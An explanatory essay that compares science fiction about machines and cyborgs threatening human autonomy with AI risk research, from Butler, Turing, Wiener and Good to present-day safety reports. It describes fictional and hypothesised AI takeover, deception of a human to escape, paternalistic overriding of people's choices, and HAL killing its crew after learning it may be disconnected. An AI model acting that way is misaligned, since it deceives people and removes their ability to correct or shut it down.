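# AI and cyborgs as threats to human autonomy in fiction, and how the stories compare with AI risk research

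## What does it mean for a machine to threaten human autonomy?

Machines that take over decisions people used to make for themselves are one of the most familiar subjects in science fiction, and the same prospect now concerns scientists, technology companies and governments. The machine may be a robot, a computer in command of a country's weapons, or a device inside a person's head. In Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (1947), a salesman named Underhill finds that robots built to serve people and guard them from harm have taken charge of his home. They do the cooking because kitchen knives are dangerous, and they install doors that only robots can open. By the end Underhill has nothing left to do, but he tells the robots he is happy because he knows they operate on the brains of unhappy people.

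Underhill has food, company and nearly perfect safety, but he lacks autonomy, the capacity to make decisions and act on them for reasons he accepts as his own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), philosophical accounts of autonomy commonly set two conditions. Competence means that a person can reason, control herself and avoid systematic self-deception. Authenticity means that the desires and values that move her are in some sense hers, and that nobody planted them by manipulation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the most capable AI systems, also includes agency, meaning the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out one's choices. Some philosophers would treat agency as part of "freedom" and use "autonomy" only for the independence of the desires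 themselves. The wider definition suits this subject better because fictional machines block what people do about as often as they change what people want.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes basic autonomy, the status of a responsible adult who can speak for herself, from ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody attains. Williamson's story is about losing basic autonomy. The effects that researchers have measured so far are mostly smaller. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. This loss of competence is worrying for patients, but the clinicians still run their own lives. It is unclear whether many such losses could add up to something worse. Researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in people's dealings with AI and few long-term studies, and Bengio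 and colleagues call the possibility of society-wide effects highly speculative.

### Free will, welfare and survival

Critics often describe stories like Williamson's as stories about free will, the power to choose that makes a person the source of an action. Philosophers have argued for some two thousand years over what that power involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) lists among the open questions whether free will requires that a person could have done otherwise, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the very existence of free will as controversial.

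We don't need to settle that argument to see what a machine could take away. In a passage reproduced by The Information Philosopher, the philosopher Robert Kane defines free will as the power to be the ultimate creator of some of one's own purposes. He thinks this power is incompatible with determinism, the thesis that earlier events fix everything that happens later. But he concedes that freedom from political oppression would be worth having even in a determined world. If determinism is true, a prisoner and her jailer both lack free will in Kane's sense, but their lives still differ greatly, and the robots' doors make the same kind of difference.

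Some of the confusion comes from scholarship. Harry Frankfurt proposed that a person's will is free when she has a desire and also wants that desire to move her to act. A reluctant smoker fails this test because he wants a cigarette but doesn't want that desire to make him smoke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* point out that later writers adopted Frankfurt's account of free will as a model of autonomy.

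A person's welfare, meaning how well her life goes for her, can rise while her autonomy falls. She can be safe and happy and still not govern her own life. Paternalism, which is interference with someone's actions or knowledge against her will and for her own good, can have this effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, paternalism is offensive because it involves the judgment that she cannot decide for herself how best to pursue her own good. The interference may make her better off and still show her less respect than leaving her to make her own mistakes.

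Welfare and autonomy are hard to separate completely. John Stuart Mill counted autonomy among "the elements of well-being". If he was right, a machine that ran people's lives for their benefit would deny them part of that benefit, and so fail by its own standard. Only someone who measures welfare by safety or pleasant feelings alone could consider the machine a complete success. Williamson's robots measure it in roughly that way, which is why Underhill's complaints can't change what they do.

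Survival is a separate matter from autonomy. Extinction ends autonomy, but a story in which machines kill everyone is hardly about self-government, since nobody is left to live under the machines' rule. Much research on AI risk concerns survival, so it is easy to confuse the danger in a film about subjection with the danger in an argument about extinction. Bengio and colleagues keep the two apart by defining loss of control without reference to deaths, as a scenario in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it. They also define a passive loss of control, in which no machine attacks or disobeys, but people come to rely on AI for so many important decisions that they gradually lose control.

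### One person and a whole people

Underhill loses control of his own life, but a people can also lose control of its common affairs. Sources use "autonomy" differently here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy limits autonomy, in the sense that grounds individual rights and responsibility, to individual persons rather than groups or peoples. Bengio and colleagues define both individual and collective autonomy. Collective autonomy, for which the older political name is self-determination, is a group's effective capacity to form and act on shared beliefs, values and goals, without undue outside influence and with meaningful options open to it.

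Either kind of autonomy can be lost without the other. Citizens might choose their work, friends and religion while a computer controls their government. Automated systems might also steer each voter's private choices in a country that keeps its parliament and elections. It also matters which humans keep control. If a dictator commands an obedient army of machines, humanity has in one sense not lost control to AI, because a human is still in charge, but everyone else has lost self-determination. Requiring only that "humans" stay in control does not distinguish this case from a democracy.

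Consent makes both kinds harder to judge. Suppose a woman, well informed and under no pressure, asks a machine to manage her life. On a procedural view of autonomy, she remains autonomous because the way she reached the decision was her own. On a substantive view, a person who lives under another's command is not autonomous, even if she chose to live that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem with each view. A procedural theorist has to call some people autonomous whose lives most observers would call oppressive, while a substantive theorist risks applying the word only to ways of life he or she approves of. The same disagreement would arise if an electorate voted to hand its government to a machine, with the added difficulty that later generations would never have voted on it.

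### Four ways to lose autonomy

A machine can take autonomy away by force. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), an American defence computer uses nuclear missiles to make governments obey it. Force restricts a person's agency but may leave the rest of the person unchanged. The reference article *Autonomy* on Encyclopedia.com explains that someone with the capacity for autonomy may still act non-autonomously on a particular occasion, for example under coercion. The victims of Colossus know what they want and who is stopping them, which may be one reason why resistance and revolt fit so well into stories of this type.

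A machine can also take away people's autonomy by caring for them in ways that override their choices, as Williamson's robots do when they remove the kitchen knives. The machine again blocks what people try to do, but for their own good, so they have no obvious enemy to resent. They may also lose competence, since people who never have to decide anything get little practice in deciding.

Deception and influence work differently, because the victim does what he wants to do. In *Ex Machina* (2014), a robot shut in a research compound convinces a young programmer that she cares for him so that he will help her escape. Nobody forces him, but the robot's deception makes his decision less authentic. Bengio and colleagues define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of a goal, and manipulation as changing someone's beliefs or behaviour to achieve a goal without that person's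 full awareness or understanding. Influence alone does not threaten autonomy. A machine that openly changed a person's mind with a sound argument would leave her as autonomous as before, but it is hard to say where argument stops and manipulation starts.

Finally, a machine can enter the body or the mind. In the *Star Trek: The Next Generation* episode "The Best of Both Worlds" (1990), the Borg, a collective of part-machine beings, fit Captain Picard with implants and use his knowledge and voice against his own fleet. A more thorough implant would be a problem for Frankfurt's test. If it gave someone both a desire to obey and wholehearted approval of that desire, she would pass the test, yet hardly anyone would call her self-governing. Critics of Frankfurt had already made this complaint about ordinary oppression, which can distort a person's approval of her desires as thoroughly as the desires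 themselves. Several philosophers have responded by adding the condition that a desire counts as a person's own only if she acquired it in an acceptable way. The implanted desire fails that condition even if she approves of it.

The comparison of fiction with research covers these four types of threat in order. A single plot may use several. Williamson's robots, for example, begin by caring for people and later operate on those who remain unhappy.

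### Machines, cyborgs and the argument over risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to machine-based systems that can perform tasks that typically require human intelligence, such as generating text. In fiction, an AI is usually a character with a voice and a will. In current research, it is more often a computer program that has learned patterns from vast amounts of data and has no body or settled personality. However, companies increasingly build such programs into agents that use tools and carry out long tasks with little human oversight. A superintelligence is a mind that far outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task. Many fictional machines are superintelligent, and many arguments about the most severe AI risks assume that engineers will one day build a superintelligence.

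Engineers also call a system "autonomous" when it works without human control or supervision. Carina Prunkl asks in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the 'autonomy' of AI systems?* whether the spread of such systems puts human autonomy at risk. The two senses of the word differ, so a machine can be autonomous without reducing anyone's autonomy. A passenger who takes a driverless train to visit a friend, for example, gives up none of her self-government. The risk depends on which decisions people hand over and whether they can take them back.

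A cyborg is a living being whose body or mind works together with built-in artificial parts. The term comes from research on space flight in 1960 and did not originally suggest a threat. By this definition, a person with a pacemaker is a cyborg, but the killer in *The Terminator* (1984) is a robot covered in living tissue, even though the film calls it a cyborg. A cyborg therefore threatens autonomy only if some further condition is met, such as somebody else controlling the artificial parts.

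Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Bengio and colleagues define alignment more broadly to include human values and norms as well as intentions, and they note that the values may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The choice of values matters for autonomy because a system that faithfully carries out a tyrant's wishes is aligned with the tyrant. A system can also be misaligned without malice or disobedience, if it pursues an objective that imperfectly represents what its developers wanted. Williamson's robots fit this pattern closely, since they take their instruction to protect people further than anyone who wanted protection had in mind.

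The AI risk discourse is the public and scholarly argument over whether advanced AI could cause catastrophe or a permanent loss of human control. Researchers, companies, governments and their critics all take part. Bengio and colleagues drew on more than 100 experts, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the panel that advised them. The reviewers of the text included companies that build the systems in question, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, and civil society groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. The United Nations' own scientific panel released a preliminary report in July 2026. At the release, the United Nations (2026) described the panel as warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026) lists seven domains in the panel's findings, one of which groups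 autonomy with cultural benefits and child safety.

Some critics have been involved in these bodies. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who argues that AI is a normal technology whose effects will spread gradually and remain open to human control, was a senior adviser to Bengio and colleagues, as was Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Other critics reject the discourse more completely and say that talk of machines taking over came from films and belongs there.

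## How did the idea of machines taking control pass between fiction and science?

Novelists were the first to describe the fear that machines might take control. They did so before cinema existed, and they drew on the science of their day. From 1951, a few mathematicians who knew the novels began to argue seriously that it could happen. How far the idea came from fiction depends on what they borrowed. Scientists may take an argument from a story, use the story to illustrate an argument they already have, or mention it only because their audience will recognise the name.

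### Shelley, Butler, Čapek and Asimov

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the student Victor Frankenstein builds a creature rather than a machine. He makes it out of material from dissecting rooms and slaughterhouses, brings it to life and abandons it in horror. In the preface to the first edition, Shelley's husband Percy appealed to science to defend the premise. He claimed that Erasmus Darwin, a physician and the grandfather of Charles Darwin, had thought such an event possible.

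Parts of the novel come close to the later fear of machines taking control. The creature demands a mate, and Victor starts to make one but tears her apart, fearing that the pair would have children who would endanger the human species. The creature replies that Victor may be his maker but must now obey him. But the creature wants company more than power, and he turned to violence only after people had repeatedly driven him away. Later writers could take from Shelley the story of a maker who loses control of what he has made, but not a general reason why people would lose control of their inventions.

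Samuel Butler, an Englishman, was farming sheep in New Zealand when he read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. In 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*, printed his letter "Darwin among the Machines" under a pseudonym. Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life that evolves much faster than plants or animals because humans do the selecting. People keep the machines that work well, scrap the rest, and give each generation more power to regulate itself. Butler expects that humans will one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He thinks they may well be better off that way, since the machines will need them and treat them kindly. Yet he ends the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed at once, and says that if people cannot do this, their servitude has already begun.

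Butler developed the argument in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a traveller reaches a country whose people destroyed nearly all their advanced machinery after reading a treatise called "The Book of the Machines". The treatise, most of which appears in the novel, first answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce by comparing them to red clover, which needs bees to reproduce just as machines need people. It then argues that people can no longer do without machines, and would be extinct in six weeks if they lost every tool and all knowledge of how to make more. It adds that they cannot stop improving machines, because anyone who neglects the best machinery loses out to competitors who use it, and that they would never think of rebelling, because each improvement is small and convenient.

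This argument does not require machines to think, want anything or disobey. Each buyer of a better engine chooses freely, yet the buyers together lose the power to choose differently, so they lose their collective autonomy without a tyrant taking it away. It is unclear how seriously Butler meant this. He denied that he was mocking Darwin, but he also invented a second Erewhonian author, who replies that machines are only extra limbs of the human body and no more a threat than an arm.

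Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) added the uprising. Čapek took the word "robot" from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour, and his robots are made of artificial living matter, not metal. A factory sells them as cheap workers, governments buy them as soldiers, and people stop working and then stop having children. A scientist at the factory alters some of the robots to make them more like people. The robots then kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. By then humanity already depends on the robots, much as Butler described, and the massacre completes its decline. Later stories often included a massacre without this earlier decline.

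Isaac Asimov, who wrote his first robot story in 1939 at 19, complained that in story after story people created robots and the robots destroyed them. He called the underlying fear the "Frankenstein complex". He thought it foolish because engineers would obviously build safeguards into robots, just as they put hilts on knives and banisters on stairs. His own safeguards were the Three Laws of Robotics, set out in the story "Runaround" (1942). Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Under the Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. Under the Third, it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two.

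Asimov did not assume that the Laws would work smoothly. In "Runaround", two men on Mercury casually order an expensive robot to fetch selenium from a pool. Danger near the pool triggers the robot's Third Law, which its makers had strengthened to protect their investment, and the pull of that law exactly balances the weakly worded order. The robot circles the pool while the men's protection against the heat runs down, until one of them walks into danger to trigger the First Law. Asimov replaced the rebellious machine with an obedient one that goes wrong, and in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) such machines run the world economy. He took only a name from Shelley, and arguably the wrong one, since Victor failed by deserting his creature and never tried to build safeguards into it.

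### Turing and Wiener

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, was the first well-known scientist to say publicly that machines would probably take control. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, he said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012). He finished the sentence by referring his listeners to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

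Turing listed the chapters on machines from Butler's *Erewhon* in the bibliography of his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. He expected machines to get ahead because they would learn from experience, would not die, and could improve their thinking by talking to each other. In Butler's novel, machines get ahead without any intelligence, because people need them and compete to improve them. Turing took the outcome from *Erewhon* but gave it a new cause, so the novel provides little more than a name for his prediction. The change mattered because most later arguments about AI takeover begin, as Turing's does, with machines that think better than people. Butler's argument about dependence attracted far less attention from scientists.

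Norbert Wiener made more use of stories. He was an American mathematician and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacks the popular belief that machines can produce only what people put into them. He complains that people laughed off Butler's prediction because this belief led them to assume they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. He grants that machines in Butler's time supplied only power, but argues that the assumption no longer held because machines had since begun to do some thinking and communicating.

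Wiener's evidence was an IBM program that played checkers (draughts). A simple game-playing program gives fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, then picks the move with the highest total. The IBM program could also pause to review its past games, work out which weights would best have separated wins from losses, and play on with those. After 10 to 20 hours of this it could beat the man who had programmed it, although it was still clumsy at finishing off a game it was winning. Wiener concludes that such a program has escaped its maker's complete control.

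A board game is weak support for such a large conclusion, since the programmer could switch the machine off whenever he liked. But Wiener also makes an argument about speed. People may be able to understand anything a machine does if they have enough time, but the machine can finish its task before they do, just as a driver who reacts too slowly may already have hit the wall. Wiener applies this to war, where he expected learning machines to help decide when to launch missiles. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, so its programmers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the country.

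Wiener draws on tales about magic. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he cannot make it stop. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as a payment from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. The magic in such tales carries out a request literally, even when the person meant something else. Wiener warns that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". This is an early statement of what researchers now call the alignment problem.

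The tales illustrate Wiener's argument, but it doesn't depend on them. He makes the same point without magic by describing a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Butler's role in the article is even smaller. Wiener mentions him twice, both times for the prediction that machines will dominate mankind, and never uses his argument about evolution and dependence. Wiener reaches the same prediction by comparing machines to slaves. A master wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, and Wiener thinks nobody can be completely both. He thinks clever Greek slaves must often have directed their duller Roman owners, and he expects something similar as machines improve.

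Four months later *Science* printed a reply by Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program. Samuel called his reply a refutation and wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are its programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. He could imagine programs that changed their own rules, and even machines that designed better machines, but only if someone had first told them how. He thought there would always be a gap between carrying out human wishes, however elaborately, and having a will of one's own. To deny this, in his view, one had to believe either in magic or that human beings have no free will.

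Samuel knew the program better than Wiener did, and his reply fairly answers anyone who thinks that a machine playing good checkers has begun to rebel. It is a much weaker answer to Wiener's main point. The bottle factory has no will, and it ruins its owner because it follows its instructions exactly. Samuel seems to have assumed that a machine without a will cannot threaten anyone's control, and Wiener's examples were meant to show that it can. Samuel did allow one possible exception for large artificial neural networks, machines loosely modelled on the brain, whose behaviour might be unpredictable because nobody would know their internal connections in detail. He set the worry aside because the networks of 1960 were closer in size to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain. Today's language models are very large neural networks, so his exception now covers the systems that people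 argue about most.

Later writers on AI risk have reused the tales Wiener chose. The post *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* notes a strong overlap between Wiener's article and discussions on LessWrong, the online forum where the post appeared and where many arguments about AI risk were first made. It quotes the war game and the apprentice as examples. In 2012 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, used the apprentice to explain why it is hard to tell a machine to make people happy. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes Marcus to attack all scenarios of this kind.

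### Good and the intelligence explosion

Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war, gave the argument about machine intelligence its best-known form. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good does not state the next step, which is that the better machines would also be better designers and could repeat the process. He calls the result an "intelligence explosion" and says it would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough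 to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good then remarks that people seldom make this point outside science fiction, and that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". It isn't clear whether "this point" means the intelligence explosion or the condition about docility, which comes immediately before the remark. Either way, he seems to acknowledge that novelists made the point first. Yet for the explosion he cites only three of his own earlier pieces, the oldest a book review from 1951.

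Two of the three set the argument out plainly, and neither credits a story. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the text of a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) imagines spending 100 million dollars on a machine good enough to design a better one. He says an "explosion" will then occur and machines will take over all the problems of science and technology. The result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and he says the important thing will be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. He also suspects that no artificial brain will be of much use until it is close to some critical size, in which case the world would pass very quickly from having no good machines to having a great many. He favours research on ordinary computers because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

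Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, argues for an intelligence explosion in a different way. The hard part, in his view, is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years involved human forms, so the step from lizard to baby should be comparatively small, and the step from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton smaller still. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a bigger and cheaper one.

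One borrowing from fiction does involve an argument. In the 1965 paper, Good mentions a science fiction story, which he doesn't name, about a machine that refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He treats this as a real objection to his theory and answers that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. He had raised the same objection in 1962 and given much the same answer, but without mentioning a story. He may have had the story in mind then, or he may have come across it later and recognised the objection as his own.

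The weak step in Good's reasoning is the repeated improvement. By his definition, the first machine can improve on human designs, but later rounds of improvement could be smaller or slower. An editor of the volume containing the 1962 essay made this point in a note, saying that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them. Good considered whether brains above a certain size become impossible to organise, as large businesses sometimes do. He thought such a limit was unlikely, but offered little evidence.

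The docility condition is also open to question, and Wiener had in effect already questioned it when he wrote that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. Good was more hopeful, and his 1965 paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. He puts the machine's value at a "megakeynes", a million times another writer's estimate of what the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth to the world, "although the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative. His forecasts were too optimistic, since he guessed in 1962 that the machine would arrive in 1978 and in 1965 thought it more likely than not before the end of the century. His prediction of the design was more accurate. He expected a vast artificial neural network, trained partly by reward and punishment and fluent in ordinary language.

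Good expected the machines to make political and economic suggestions after the explosion, and joked that people would accept them if the machines came in sufficiently impressive boxes. He wanted a single machine under the control of the United Nations. He supposed that if America and Russia each built one first, the two machines would meet, perhaps by satellite, and decide to join together, which he called a possible route to world government. Four years later the British novelist D. F. Jones published *Colossus*, the source of the 1970 film, in which an American and a Soviet defence computer join together and then rule the world. The resemblance may be a coincidence. In both versions nobody asks the world's population whether it wants to be governed this way, but only Jones treats that as a disaster.

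### *2001* and the singularity

Good soon played a small part in science fiction himself. Stanley Kubrick consulted him about computers for the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), along with Marvin Minsky, who had helped to found the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with Kubrick, put both men into the accompanying novel, where they discover in the 1980s how to grow neural networks automatically. Their work leads to HAL, the ship's computer that kills most of its crew. The advisers helped to make HAL technically believable. But HAL neither improves itself nor designs a successor, so the story uses Good's name without his argument, much as Turing had used Butler's.

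Vernor Vinge wrote science fiction and taught mathematics at San Diego State University. In 1993 he gave a paper called *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. By "singularity" he meant a point beyond which the old ways of predicting the future stop working. He traced this use of the word to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's account of a conversation with John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing.

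To explain how machines could far surpass humans, Vinge quoted Good's passage on the intelligence explosion. He accepted the argument but thought Good had avoided its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would not be a tool of humans, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also doubted that people could keep the machine safely locked up, or that rules like Asimov's would control it.

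Vinge took his argument from Good, but his idea that the future becomes unpredictable came at least partly from trying to write novels. He said that authors who wanted to set realistic stories in the far future kept getting stuck because they could not portray characters much more intelligent than themselves. In his own novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), most of humanity has vanished during a period of runaway progress, and the few who missed it cannot work out what happened. This limit on what human authors can imagine gives some reason to distrust confident predictions about superintelligence, whether hopeful or gloomy, but it is not evidence that a superintelligence will exist.

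Researchers on AI risk took up Vinge's 1993 essay more readily than the novels. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superhuman AI, list it with works by Turing, Good and Minsky as earlier discussions of whether an intelligence explosion is likely. Some later researchers, like Vinge, have written fiction as well as arguments.

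## Why do stories about threatening machines keep taking the same form?

In the late 1880s the British novelist Reginald Colebrooke Reade wrote two novels in which intelligent machines revolt and nearly exterminate humanity. According to the Taipei Times (2023), the revolt begins when a railway locomotive becomes sentient, and it eventually spreads to every machine. A century later the *Terminator* films replaced the locomotive with Skynet, an American defence computer, and kept much of the rest of the plot. The technology had changed completely, so it can't explain why the plot stayed so similar. The plot has lasted largely for practical reasons. Anyone who writes a story about humans losing control meets the same few problems, and writers keep using the solutions that work.

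### How the conventions help a storyteller

A plot needs a turning point, and a machine that wakes up at a definite moment supplies one, dividing ordinary life from the war that follows. In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), Skynet becomes self-aware at 2.14 a.m. on 29 August 1997. Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, a study of AI in the popular imagination, finds a tipping point in all the main films he discusses, and calls it the "novum", a term he takes from the critic Darko Suvin. Butler's takeover is gradual and has no such moment, which may be why he put the argument into a treatise inside *Erewhon* and not into the plot.

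Goode goes further and says that the classic stories all show a machine gaining consciousness and rebelling against its makers. That claim is too strong for *2001*. The crew already treat HAL as a colleague when it first appears, and HAL starts killing them after it learns that they may disconnect it.

Once the machine is awake, writers usually give it a human reason to attack. In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), a military computer kills everyone on Earth except five people, whom it tortures for more than a century because it hates the species that made it. HAL's failing is closer to pride. Nieubuurt (2025), in *Artificial Beings Have Always Inspired Awe*, points to HAL's boast that no computer of its series has ever made a mistake, and sees HAL as a mind cleverer than ours that still has a human ego. Readers understand hatred and pride without explanation.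 Using these motives also lets authors avoid the problem Vinge described, that they cannot portray a mind far beyond their own.

In *Golem XIV*, Stanisław Lem attempted the harder task of making a machine seem alien. According to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, his supercomputer stops helping people to win wars because it considers war illogical. The machine does seem alien, but most of the book is its lectures, and there is hardly any plot.

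Software also gives film-makers nothing to film. Giving it a voice or a body solves this and lets the other characters plead with it or fight it. Kubrick used a red light and a calm voice in *2001*. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the computer has its designers build it a voice, and in *The Matrix* (1999), the machines police their simulated world through agents who look like men in dark suits.

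The human characters also need some chance of winning. Skynet has an army and a time machine, but most of *The Terminator* follows a single robot hunting a waitress through Los Angeles. Kanta Dihal, who studies how people imagine AI, says in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* that if Asimov's Three Laws worked perfectly, there would be no story. A machine with perfect control over people would also leave a thriller writer with no plot. The superintelligence that Good and Vinge imagined would presumably win before the hero noticed anything, so writers make it only as capable as a strong human opponent.

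Even so, a few characters have to beat an enormous enemy within two hours, and a single weak point makes that possible. An astronaut shuts HAL down by pulling out its memory units one by one. In the second part of "The Best of Both Worlds", the android Data reaches the Borg through Picard's implants and commands them to sleep. In the *Star Trek* episode "The Changeling" (1967), Captain Kirk makes a deadly machine destroy itself by proving to it that it has made mistakes. The writer can show the weakness early so that the victory seems earned.

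Human victory is the least dependable convention. Goode suggests that fiction can be cathartic because it lets people feel their unease about AI as part of entertainment, and a happy ending presumably helps with that. But audiences also seem willing to accept human defeat as long as they have had a contest to watch, and plenty of famous stories have no happy ending. In *Colossus*, as the Sun Journal recounts, the humans rebel, fail and end up dependent on the computers. Only one man survives in *R.U.R.*, and the first *Terminator* film ends with its heroine facing a war that she cannot prevent.

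E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) uses almost none of these conventions. People live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine brings them food, air, music and conversation. The Machine never becomes conscious, has no goals and fights nobody. Its users come to worship it and forget how to repair it, and they die when it breaks down. The drama comes from a quarrel between a woman who is content with this life and her son, who wants to see the surface of the Earth. The conventions are therefore convenient but unnecessary for a writer who can find the conflict among the people.

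### Friendly machines, and hopes that turn into fears

Many fictional machines threaten nobody. The Royal Society, which held four workshops on stories about AI in 2017 and 2018, traces imaginative thinking about intelligent machines back at least to Homer's *Iliad*, in which golden maids who can think and speak help the god Hephaestus to walk. Goode names Data and the small rubbish-collecting robot of *WALL-E* (2008) as modern examples. Yet *WALL-E* also has a spaceship's red-eyed autopilot that locks up the captain to stop him taking the passengers home. The captain wins by reaching its only switch and turning it to manual.

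Researchers who classify fictional machines find much more variety than famous films suggest. In *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) analysed 115 fictional AI systems, chosen with help from critics and a writer from Japan's association of science fiction authors. They scored each system on nine characteristics and used statistics to sort the systems into four groups: human-like characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles and equipment, and infrastructure. The intelligence and humanity scales separated the groups best, and none of the scales measured hostility. In *Human-AI Relationships in Fiction*, researchers at the University of Tsukuba similarly describe roles that range from simple tool through supporter and companion to equal partner, and agents that pursue their own goals are only one possibility.

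Neither project shows how common threatening machines are in fiction. Osawa and colleagues chose their machines for diversity, so their set will contain more unusual cases than a random one would. The share of killer robots among machines in all published fiction might be much larger or much smaller.

Cave and Dihal (2019) produced the most influential classification of people's hopes and fears about AI. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, they surveyed 300 fictional and nonfictional works and identified four hopes, each with a matching fear. Machines might let people live much longer (immortality), but those people might lose their identity in the process (inhumanity). Machines might free people from work (ease) or make them redundant (obsolescence). They might fulfil people's desires (gratification) until people no longer had any use for each other (alienation).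 They might also give people power over others (dominance) or turn against their users (uprising).

In each pair, the hope comes true while people control the machine, and the fear comes true when they lose control. In a lecture at Cambridge, Dihal explains that control is so hard to keep in these stories because a machine would need humanlike qualities to do what people hope for, and the same qualities would let it choose to do something else. On this view, the perfect servant and the rebel are the same character, so a writer who begins with one can easily end with the other.

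Many stories fit the scheme well, but some cause trouble for the claim about control. Underhill, in "With Folded Hands", gets both halves of the second pair at once, since he has no work and no purpose. In *The Stepford Wives* (1975), the husbands of an American town murder their wives and replace them with obedient robots. The film is frightening because the men keep control of the robots, and it shows why the scheme needs a gendered reading like the one in *Helen A'Loy and other tales of female automata*. Whether a machine fulfils a hope or a fear may depend on who controls it, because one person's gratification or dominance can be another person's subjection. The scheme also has no pair for deception, which the robot in *Ex Machina* uses to get free.

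The choice of works also limits the study. Most of the fiction that Cave and Dihal cite is in English, with *R.U.R.* and the Greek epic *Argonautica* as exceptions. Their nonfiction ranges from the predictions of the inventor Ray Kurzweil to the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, who sent bombs to people he associated with modern technology. A collection like this can show which hopes and fears people express, and Cave and Dihal claim only to categorise some of the fundamental ones. It gives no reliable measure of how often each occurs, and it is of little use for studying countries whose stories are mostly in other languages.

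### The servant, the uncanny, the apocalypse and the self

Threatening machines in stories behave as they do because the plot requires it, but invaders or wild animals could fill the same role. Scholars have several explanations for why machines in particular seem likely to revolt.

One explanation is that the machine stands for a servant or slave. Goode points out that *R.U.R.* and Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927) reflected the industrial conflicts of their time. He compares such stories to the philosopher Hegel's account of master and slave, in which the master comes to depend on the slave's work, as humanity does in *R.U.R.* *Why We Fear AI* compares the machine to the employer instead of the worker, and treats the machine's apparent will as capital's drive for profit. Noema's *Uncanny Valets* suggests that because managers can treat workers as interchangeable parts, robots come to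 symbolise the loss of free will and individuality for the workers who remain.

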